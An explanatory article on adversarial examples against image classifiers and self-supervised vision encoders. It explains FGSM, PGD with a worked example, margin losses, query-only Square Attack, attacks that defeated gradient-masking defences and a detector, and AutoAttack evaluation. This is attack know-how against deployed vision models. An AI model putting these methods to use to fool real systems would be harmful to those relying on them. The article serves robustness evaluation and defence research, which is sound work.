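# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and self-supervised vision encoders

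## Images, classifiers and pretrained encoders

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though its true label has not changed. In image classification, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. For example, it can change a classifier's answer for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon", often with high confidence. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to compute the change, usually using the model itself or a similar one.

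Research on adversarial examples began with classifiers, which output a category. Many vision systems now build on an encoder, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a vector of numbers (an embedding) for other components to use. A medical classifier and a photo search engine can use the same public encoder, so a weakness in it may affect both. How much it affects them may depend on whether the encoder learned from human labels and on how much the attacker knows about the rest of the system.

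### From pixels to a loss

A digital colour image is an array of numbers. Models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers and can be treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Software normally divides the values by 255, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 and one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004.

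For an ImageNet classifier the last layer outputs 1,000 real numbers, one per category, known as logits. The category with the largest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax converts the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These are the "confidences" that papers report. Because softmax uses an exponential, modest changes in the logits can change them a lot. For example, if the logits are 4 for panda, 2 for gibbon and 1 for bear, softmax gives panda 84%, gibbon 11% and bear 4%. Raising only the gibbon logit by 3 gives gibbon 72% and panda 27%. The formula doesn't guarantee that a classifier is right 72% of the time when its confidence is 72%, and on adversarial examples it can be wrong with 99% confidence.

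The loss measures how bad an output is, given the true label y. Image classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the confidence in the true category. In the example it rises from 0.17 to 1.33. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled images. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the optimiser moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

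An attacker runs the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL. For each of the 150,528 values, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, computes it in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Gradient attacks use it to change the pixels in a direction that raises the loss, in one step or many.

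### The formal definition and the meaning of 8/255

Let x be an image, y its true label, fₖ(x) the logit of category k, and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, define the adversarial examples of x as all valid images x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε  and  argmaxₖ fₖ(x′) ≠ y.

The first condition uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value. The second condition requires some wrong category to have the largest logit. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead chooses a particular wrong category t and requires t to have the largest logit.

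Other work poses the problem as a maximisation. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) looks for the perturbation δ, with norm at most ε, that maximises the loss on x + δ. The two versions are nearly equivalent. With 1,000 categories, a cross-entropy loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer and one above ln 1,000 (about 6.9) guarantees a wrong one, but between those values the answer can be correct or wrong.

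Under this definition, an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an adversarial example of itself, so robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) can never exceed clean accuracy (the share classified correctly without any changes). The definition also assumes that the true label is the same for every image within the budget, which is reasonable only while ε is small. An attack may fail to find adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy measured with a particular attack can be too high, and a better attack can lower it. Zhang and Evans reserve the term "certified robust" for images that provably have no adversarial examples, and they call the exact check computationally intractable.

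A common budget is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. For a dark orange pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 3, red may then range from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 11, since it cannot fall below zero. That allows 17 × 17 × 12 = 3,468 colours, and a person would call nearly all of them the same dark orange. The attacker may change all 50,176 pixels at once, each independently.

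The L2 norm instead measures the straight-line distance between two images, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If every value in a 224 × 224 image changes by 8/255, the L∞ norm of the change is about 0.03, but the L2 norm is about 12. Readers therefore need to know the norm to interpret a budget. They also need to know the scale of the pixel values, because many networks rescale their input before the first layer.

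Researchers conventionally use an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten categories, and 4/255 for ImageNet. These conventions make results comparable, but neither number is a measured threshold of human vision. Zhang and Evans concede that such norms are not an adequate measure of perceptual similarity, and Modas treats the norm as a proxy for perceptibility, which he considers subjective. A pattern that changes pixels by eight brightness levels may be visible against a clear sky but not in foliage. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is practically invisible, yet it can change values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255. The L∞ budget is still useful because it is a simple limit that anyone can check, and the changes it allows should not affect a model's prediction.

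### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in the valid range, rather than limiting the perturbation's size in advance. They tested several networks, including AlexNet, whose win in the 2012 ImageNet competition had made deep learning the dominant method in computer vision. Small perturbations made AlexNet answer "ostrich" for a series of photographs it had previously classified correctly. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data, so the errors were hard to attribute to a quirk of one training run.

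In the same year, a group working on computer security reached a similar method. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to alter inputs so that support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and small neural networks misclassified them. They demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey-scale pixels. They changed a "3" by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of about six per pixel, until a linear classifier reliably labelled it "7", although it only weakly resembled a 7.

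Their main experiment used malicious PDF files. The detector counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the file. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The attack was at first much less effective against the neural networks, because it halted after a few steps in flat regions of their output function, where the gradient was close to zero. When the group added a term that drew the altered files towards known harmless ones, the attack worked on the neural networks too.

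Security and vision research limit the attacker's changes for different reasons. An altered malware file must still do its damage, and its appearance doesn't matter, while an altered image must keep its meaning for a person, which vision research came to approximate by requiring the change to be small. The security work is also older. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004 and objects to accounts that date it from 2014, when the work on deep networks began to draw wide attention. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could defeat a linear filter and leave the message readable.

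The best-known adversarial image is a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a perturbation computed in a single step from the gradient with respect to the pixels changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. The classifier labelled the perturbation alone "nematode", a kind of roundworm, with only 8.2% confidence, so the perturbation isn't simply a faint picture of a gibbon.

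The budget in that demonstration was ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The change is thus about one brightness level per value, an eighth of what 8/255 allows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same ε would be nearly two levels. A sensible budget also depends on the images. For the MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 levels, arguing that those images consist essentially of ink or no ink and remain easy for people to read.

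They also proposed that models are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, an explanation that now has several competitors.

### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks both, but may be able to send images to the system and observe the labels or confidences it returns. She may instead compute a perturbation on her own surrogate model, which may also work on the target.

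Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge by four components: the training data, the representation of the input, the learning algorithm with its training objective, and the trained parameters. In the white-box case, which they recommend for worst-case testing, the attacker knows all four. In what they call gray-box attacks, the attacker typically knows the representation and the kind of model but lacks the original data and the parameters, and so trains a substitute on similar data. They doubt that a pure black-box attacker exists, since someone attacking an image classifier for animals, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess that it learned from pictures of animals.

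The PDF experiments were an early suggestion that keeping a model's parameters secret may offer little protection. Biggio and colleagues repeated the attack without access to the target's parameters, using a surrogate trained on 100 files, which they labelled by querying the target. The attack succeeded only slightly less often than it had with full knowledge of the target. However, those classifiers were small, with about 100 input features, so the result may not hold for deep networks with 150,528 inputs.

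### Pretraining with labels, without labels and with captions

In supervised pretraining, developers train an encoder and a final classification layer together to predict human-assigned labels, most often the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then discard the final layer and use the encoder's output as the embedding. This method works well, but it needs a label for every image and trains the encoder only to distinguish images with different labels.

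Self-supervised pretraining replaces the labels with a task made from the images themselves. Most methods create two random views of an image by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, then train the encoder to give both views similar embeddings. With no other constraint, the encoder could satisfy this objective by outputting the same vector for every image, which would be useless. The main families of methods differ largely in how they prevent this collapse.

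Contrastive methods push the embeddings of different images apart. SimCLR pulls the embeddings of two views of an image together and pushes them away from those of other images in the same training batch. MoCo takes its negative examples from a queue of embeddings stored from earlier batches.

Self-distillation methods train a "student" network, without opposing examples, to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's own. This asymmetry, along with other techniques, prevents collapse in practice. BYOL introduced the scheme in 2020. DINO, from Meta's researchers, applied it to vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence. DINOv2 (2023) added a training task on hidden patches and a large curated collection of images. DINOv3 (2025) scaled the method up again and added a loss term that keeps individual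 patch embeddings from degrading during long training.

SwAV is a clustering method. It assigns each view of an image to one of a set of learned cluster centres, predicts one view's assignment from the other view, and forces the images to spread evenly over the clusters. Decorrelation methods work on the statistics of the embeddings. Barlow Twins makes each component agree across the two views while keeping different components uncorrelated. VICReg splits this objective into separate loss terms, one of which stops any component from becoming constant.

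Masked reconstruction uses one view of each image instead of a pair. MAE, the masked autoencoder, hides about three quarters of an image's patches and trains the network to predict the missing pixels from the visible patches. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would fail at this task, so collapse is not a concern.

CLIP and SigLIP differ from all of these, although people often list them together, because they learn from pairs of images and captions collected from the web. They train an image encoder and a text encoder so that each picture's embedding is close to its caption's embedding. CLIP compares each picture with all the captions in a batch at once, while SigLIP makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every pair. People wrote the captions, which carry information about meaning that the pixels alone do not supply, even though they aren't category labels. Counting CLIP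 as self-supervised would therefore confuse any comparison between training with and without human annotation.

In their standard form, none of these objectives includes perturbations computed to change the encoder's output. The crops and colour changes are random and usually visible. An encoder may become insensitive to them, but its output may still change greatly when a perturbation chosen for that purpose alters pixels by a few brightness levels. Experiments are needed to determine whether training without labels makes this less likely.

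### Putting an encoder to work

An encoder takes the least compute to use when developers freeze its weights and train one linear layer, called a linear probe, on its embeddings. The probe computes the logits as Wh + b, where h is the embedding, and training changes only W and b. A vision transformer of the common "Base" size has about 86 million weights and outputs 768 numbers per image. A probe for ten categories adds 768 × 10 + 10 = 7,690 weights. In fine-tuning, developers continue to train the encoder's own weights on the new task, usually together with a new final layer.

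Pretrained encoders are currently used both frozen and fine-tuned. *UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders on 21 ultrasound tasks, testing each one both frozen under a trained task layer and fully fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can adapt the features to the task, but it takes more computation and may overfit when data are scarce. A frozen encoder avoids much of both problems, provided that its features already contain what the task needs. Most of the ultrasound models tested had been trained by masked image modelling, the family of methods that includes MAE. The general-purpose DINOv3 matched the specialised models at outlining structures, but not at classification.

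Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial examples", also found them for a classifier built on a pretrained encoder. They trained the classifier to recognise cars from the frozen features of QuocNet, a large network that had learned from unlabelled images. Small perturbations stopped it from recognising cars, so learning the features without labels did not by itself prevent adversarial examples.

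Anyone can download many of these encoders, which is the most important fact about them for an attacker. If a company builds a linear probe on a public encoder and keeps the encoder frozen, the attacker has the architecture, the 86 million weights and the image preprocessing steps. She lacks the probe's 7,690 parameters and perhaps the list of categories. She can't compute the gradient of the company's loss, but she can compute the gradient of any function of the embedding with respect to the pixels, and the embedding is the probe's only input. This is a gray-box setting in Biggio and Roli's scheme, with only a very small part unknown.

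Fine-tuning takes away some of the attacker's knowledge because it changes the encoder's weights. The published copy is then only a surrogate for the deployed model, and how closely it matches depends on how long the training ran. CLIP is often used without further training, by comparing an image's embedding with the embeddings of category names, so an attacker who guesses the names and their wording can rebuild the entire classifier. She must still find out which encoder the system uses, but the widely used ones are few enough to try in turn.

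## How an attack computes the perturbation

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, and then needs a rule for turning that gradient into a perturbation within the budget. The rules in this section maximise a classifier's loss, but the gradient-based ones work just as well with other functions of the image, such as the distance its embedding has moved.

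### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL at the original image and δ for the perturbation. When δ is small, the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here d is the number of pixel values. The L∞ budget lets the attacker set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever she does with the others, so she can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. Either way it adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The best perturbation under the linear approximation is therefore ε·sign(g), which gives the image

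x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon". It uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it changes a pixel with little effect on the loss as much as one with a large effect. This uses no extra budget, because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change. Under an L2 budget, every pixel's change counts toward the total, and the same argument gives ε·g/‖g‖₂, which concentrates the change where the gradient is large.

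For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, and no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network's gradient changes as the image moves, so the best direction at the start of the step may be wrong by the end. At the same budget, FGSM still caused a small deep network to misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. FGSM is much weaker against networks trained to resist attack.

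### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this with FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same procedure from random points and made it the standard test under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ budget ε and a step size α it runs as follows:

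1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient.
4. Project back to the budget: if a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set the difference to exactly ε or −ε.
5. Clip any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, or stop once the model gives a wrong answer.

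The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss. Descending on the negative loss is the same thing.

A common PGD setting on CIFAR-10 is 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget ε of 8/255. The steps add up to 40/255, five times the budget, so a pixel can cross its whole permitted range and return if the gradient changes sign. With one step of size ε and no random start, PGD reduces to FGSM.

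Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of the extra steps on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist PGD. The network classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because a deep network's loss has many local maxima. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. This has held up fairly well for networks like theirs, but it fails badly for networks whose gradients are uninformative.

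### Two steps by hand

Take an "image" of three pixels with brightness levels 100, 150 and 50, and a linear classifier that chooses between "cat" and "dog". Let s be the cat logit minus the dog logit:

s = 0.04x₁ − 0.03x₂ + 0.02x₃ − 0.1

The classifier outputs "cat" when s is positive. Here s = 4.0 − 4.5 + 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.40. With two classes, softmax gives "cat" a confidence of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), or 59.9%. The true label is "cat", the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 4.

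The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is −(1 − p) × (0.04, −0.03, 0.02). The gradient's signs are always (−, +, −), so the attack darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second.

Suppose the random start adds (+3, −1, −5), which gives the image (103, 149, 45). The score rises to 0.45, which is slightly worse for the attacker. The gradient at this image is (−0.0156, +0.0117, −0.0078).

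The first step adds (−4, +4, −4), which brings the total changes to (−1, +3, −9). The third pixel's change is one level past the limit, so the projection sets it to −8. The image is now (99, 153, 42) and the score is 3.96 − 4.59 + 0.84 − 0.10 = 0.11, so the classifier still outputs "cat".

The gradient is now (−0.0189, +0.0142, −0.0095). Another step would make the total changes (−5, +7, −12), but the projection again limits the third pixel's change to −8. The image becomes (95, 157, 42) with a score of 3.80 − 4.71 + 0.84 − 0.10 = −0.17, and the classifier outputs "dog".

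| | Change from original | Image | Score s | Confidence in "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0, 0) | (100, 150, 50) | 0.40 | 59.9% | 0.513 |
| Random start | (+3, −1, −5) | (103, 149, 45) | 0.45 | 61.1% | 0.493 |
| After step 1 | (−1, +3, −8) | (99, 153, 42) | 0.11 | 52.7% | 0.640 |
| After step 2 | (−5, +7, −8) | (95, 157, 42) | −0.17 | 45.8% | 0.782 |

Because the model is linear, a single FGSM step from the original image would have done better, giving changes of (−8, +8, −8) and a score of −0.32. A third PGD step reaches the same point, and later steps stay there. No perturbation within the budget can lower the score by more than 8 × (0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.72, so the attack worked only because the original image was already close to the decision boundary. Real images have far more pixels, which makes them much easier to attack.

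### Choosing a wrong answer

The attacks described so far are untargeted. They increase the loss for the true label y to produce any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and decreases the loss for t instead. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) presents both as one algorithm with two attack directions, +∇ₓL(x, y) for the untargeted attack and −∇ₓL(x, t) for the targeted one.

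A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because only one wrong answer counts as success. Its results can also be easier to interpret. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so an untargeted attack may succeed just by making the classifier confuse a German shepherd with a Doberman, which is a fairly minor mistake. Untargeted attacks are the more demanding test of a defense, because the defense has to rule out every wrong answer.

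Targeted attacks are useful even to someone who doesn't care which error occurs. An untargeted attack tends to push the image toward the most similar-looking category and may stall before it causes an error. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) found that attacks on 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks mostly produced errors within a few pairs of classes, such as cat and dog or plane and ship. Trying several targets in turn and keeping any success often finds errors that the untargeted attack misses, but it takes several times the computation.

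### Why the loss matters

Cross-entropy is the natural loss to attack because the model learned by minimising it. However, it can fail completely on a very confident model. Write zₖ for the logit of category k and pₖ for its confidence. The gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong categories. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient in this formula approaches 0. A tiny gradient would do no harm by itself, since PGD uses only its sign. The trouble is that a computer stores numbers with limited precision, and when the coefficients are small enough it rounds them to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't move.

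The three-pixel classifier shows how little protection this gives. Multiplying its weights and constant by 1,000 leaves every decision the same but raises the score at the random start from 0.45 to 450. The confidence in "dog" is then about e⁻⁴⁵⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so PGD would stay at its starting point. A tester would record that the attack had failed, even though the image (92, 158, 42) is within the budget and the classifier still classifies it as a dog.

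This happened with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened confidences of a first. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that distillation made the inputs to the softmax very large, which stopped the usual attacks from working. They scaled those inputs back down, made two other minor changes, and got the network to give their chosen wrong label to 96.4% of handwritten digits.

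The more general remedy is to leave out the softmax and attack the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared several objectives and found that the choice could change an attack's success dramatically. Their new attacks, one for each of three norms, found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. The margin loss that now carries their names is

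CW = −z_y + max zᵢ  (over the wrong categories i).

The margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Its gradient is the gradient of the first logit minus the gradient of the second, so the coefficients are 1 and −1 and do not shrink as the model's confidence grows.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant still multiplies the CW loss, and an extreme constant could again cause numerical trouble. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore divides the CW loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and calls the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. For an image of a panda with logits of 4 for panda, 2 for gibbon and 1 for bear, the CW loss is −2 and the DLR loss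 is −2/3. Multiplying all three logits by 100 changes the CW loss to −200 but leaves the DLR loss at −2/3.

One of the CIFAR-10 models Croce and Hein tested had 81.3% clean accuracy. Under their improved version of PGD, its robust accuracy was 79.7% when the attack used cross-entropy loss, but only 41.2% when it used a targeted form of the DLR loss. Dividing the model's logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy restored most of the attack's strength, so the apparent robustness had come from the scale of the logits.

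Models with very low confidence cause a different problem, because their loss barely changes from one step to the next. Schwinn and colleagues studied one model whose highest confidence never reached 51%. Its measured robust accuracy was 52.3% with cross-entropy, 47.8% with CW and 21.3% with DLR. It fell to 7.5% with a new loss that rescales the logits to a fixed range and adds random noise to the outputs, so that the attack explores more categories. On most of the other 18 models, the new loss lowered measured accuracy by about one percentage point or less, so the familiar losses are usually adequate but occasionally greatly overestimate robustness.

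### Attacking with queries alone

An attacker who can only send images to a system and read its scores can't see the model's gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that guided guessing works surprisingly well in this setting. Successful L∞ perturbations usually change nearly every pixel value by the full ε or −ε, so the method searches only for a good pattern of signs.

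The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe in each colour channel. Convolutional networks, which process an image with small sliding filters, proved particularly sensitive to such stripes. The attack then picks a square at a random position, gives it a new random sign in each channel, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the true category's lead over the highest-scoring wrong category has fallen, and discards it otherwise. It repeats this with new squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

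The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient attack might reduce its step size. If each of the first squares covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image, it measures 50 × 50 pixels. The schedule halves their area eight times over 10,000 queries, so the last squares measure about 3 × 3.

On ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier method of its kind. It needs numerical scores for the categories, so if a system returns only a label, the attacker has to use another method. Some attackers avoid most queries by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model.

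Square Attack is also a useful check for people who have the weights, because it doesn't use gradients and so broken ones don't affect it. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. One of their gradient-based attacks left accuracy at the clean level of 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

### Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

An image counts as robust if the attack fails, even if the attack missed an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

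Carlini and Wagner contrast attacks with the other way of evaluating a network's robustness, which is to prove a lower bound. Proofs are sound but much harder to obtain. For one network trained on handwritten digits, its developers proved that at least 93.32% of test images have no adversarial example at ε = 0.3, while Croce and Hein's attacks found none for 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Most networks have no useful proof, and the only evidence of their robustness is that attacks have failed.

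Testers should therefore run several attacks on each image and count the model as correct only if it classifies the image correctly under all of them. If one attack fools the model on a third of the images and a second fools it on a different third, robust accuracy is at most one third, although each attack alone would suggest two thirds. Using more steps and random restarts can also lower the measured accuracy. On the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, 40 steps of PGD left 93.2% accuracy, and 100 steps with 20 random restarts left 89.3%.

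### Defences that hid their gradients

A defence can improve its measured robustness by making adversarial examples rarer or by making them harder for a particular attack to find. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined how often the second had happened among the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design prevented gradient attacks from working properly. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, while keeping to the perturbation budgets and attacker knowledge that each defence's paper had assumed.

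Some of the defences used an operation with no useful derivative. "Thermometer encoding", for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves every digit unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The attack used the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth ramp in the backward pass. The resulting gradient was approximate, but it was accurate enough to reduce robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) from the originally measured 50% to 0%. Against the encoding combined with adversarial training, the attack reduced robust accuracy from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

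Another defence used randomness, resizing each image by a random amount and padding it with a random border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw is unreliable for the next, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many draws. This attack reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although the defence's developers had called an attack over a large set of random choices computationally impossible.

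A third kind of defence passed the image through a long chain of computations that makes gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to "purify" each image before classification. Its reported robust accuracy of 46% fell to 9% when attackers replaced the purifier with a simple approximation in the backward pass.

Two defences did not hide their gradients. Both used adversarial training, and the attackers could not reduce the robustness claimed for either. The defence by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

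Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of unsound gradients. A single-step attack may beat a multi-step one, an attack without gradients may beat one with them, or random sampling may find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Success may also fail to grow with the budget, or fail to reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. It should reach 100% because the attacker could then replace the whole picture. Thermometer encoding had shown one of these symptoms in its own developers' experiments, where perturbations from another model reduced accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The absence of all these symptoms does not prove that the gradients are sound.

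Their main recommendation was to include an adaptive attack in every evaluation, meaning one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. A year later, Hosseini and colleagues showed why by attacking a detector presented at ICML 2019, another leading conference. The detector added noise to an image and checked whether the logits drifted towards a different category, as they tend to do for ordinary adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it had caught 99% of adversarial examples, with false alarms on 1% of normal images.

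Hosseini and colleagues changed the attack's objective so that the altered image had to fool the classifier and also produce logits similar to those of genuine images of the target category, with and without noise. Detection fell to 2.2% or less, even when they allowed 5% false alarms. They trained a new detector on these examples, which caught 62.7% of them, but attacking that detector directly cut its detection rate to 1.7%. After many rounds of attack and retraining, the detector caught 2.9%. They concluded that logits cannot reveal adversarial examples at all, which is a broad claim to base on one network and one dataset. The experiment does show that a detector's success against older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about it.

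### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and researchers often evaluate their own defences. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run the same way without adjusting it. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

The first two attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε, twice the budget, and adds some momentum from the previous step. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image found. One version runs 100 steps on cross-entropy, and the other runs 100 steps on the targeted DLR loss for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong categories.

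The third part is FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, rather than the one that produces the highest loss within a budget. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between the true category and a target category with a flat surface. The fourth part is Square Attack, which uses no gradients and is run with 5,000 queries.

Each attack in the ensemble does badly on some models where another does well. Croce and Hein compared the robust accuracy under each attack with the lowest result on the same model. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for the targeted DLR version of Auto-PGD.

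AutoAttack was tested on 49 models from recently published papers, excluding defences with random components. In 48 cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. In the remaining case, the published figure was 0.03 points lower and came from a 200-step attack with 180 restarts. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, only 1.8 points below their 20-step result from 2017.

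The choice of loss seems to have mattered more than the step size. Across the models with L∞ defences, the best fixed-step PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the CW loss. Auto-PGD's adaptive steps reduced it further, to 54.0% and 49.5% respectively.

AutoAttack made it possible to compare defences from different papers by a single number. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, adopted it as its standard measure. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 models and listed the lowest accuracy found by any known attack next to the AutoAttack accuracy. It needs the extra figure because AutoAttack, like other attacks, gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, describe it as a minimum test. Because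 its settings are public and fixed, a defence could resist all four of its attacks by chance, or its developers could tune it to do so. Any defence with an unusual design still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

### Making evaluation cheaper

A thorough evaluation takes a lot of compute. Common advice is to run PGD for 1,000 steps, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. On 50,000 ImageNet images, that could mean 50 million steps, or 100 million passes. Most of that compute goes to images on which the attack never succeeds, since the successes usually come early. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the median successful attack on a defended network took two or three steps.

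Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current image, so if the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps forever. In the three-pixel example, this happens as soon as the changes reach (−8, +8, −8), because the next step and projection lead back to the same point. On real images, the attack often alternates between two points on the edge of the budget. Their method therefore stores a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stops attacking the image when a fingerprint recurs.

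Stopping early cannot change the result, and robust accuracy was identical on all 12 defended models tested. For one ImageNet model, the total number of attack steps fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. The largest reduction was 96%. For two CIFAR-100 models it was less than 2%, because attacks on them rarely entered a cycle within 1,000 steps.

Doldo and colleagues also argue that plain PGD often beats Auto-PGD, which is harder to accept. On one well-known CIFAR-10 model, they report 69.4% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. Croce and Hein obtained 61.7% on the same model with the same loss but no restarts. Adding restarts should not weaken the attack, so the discrepancy probably comes from how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD.

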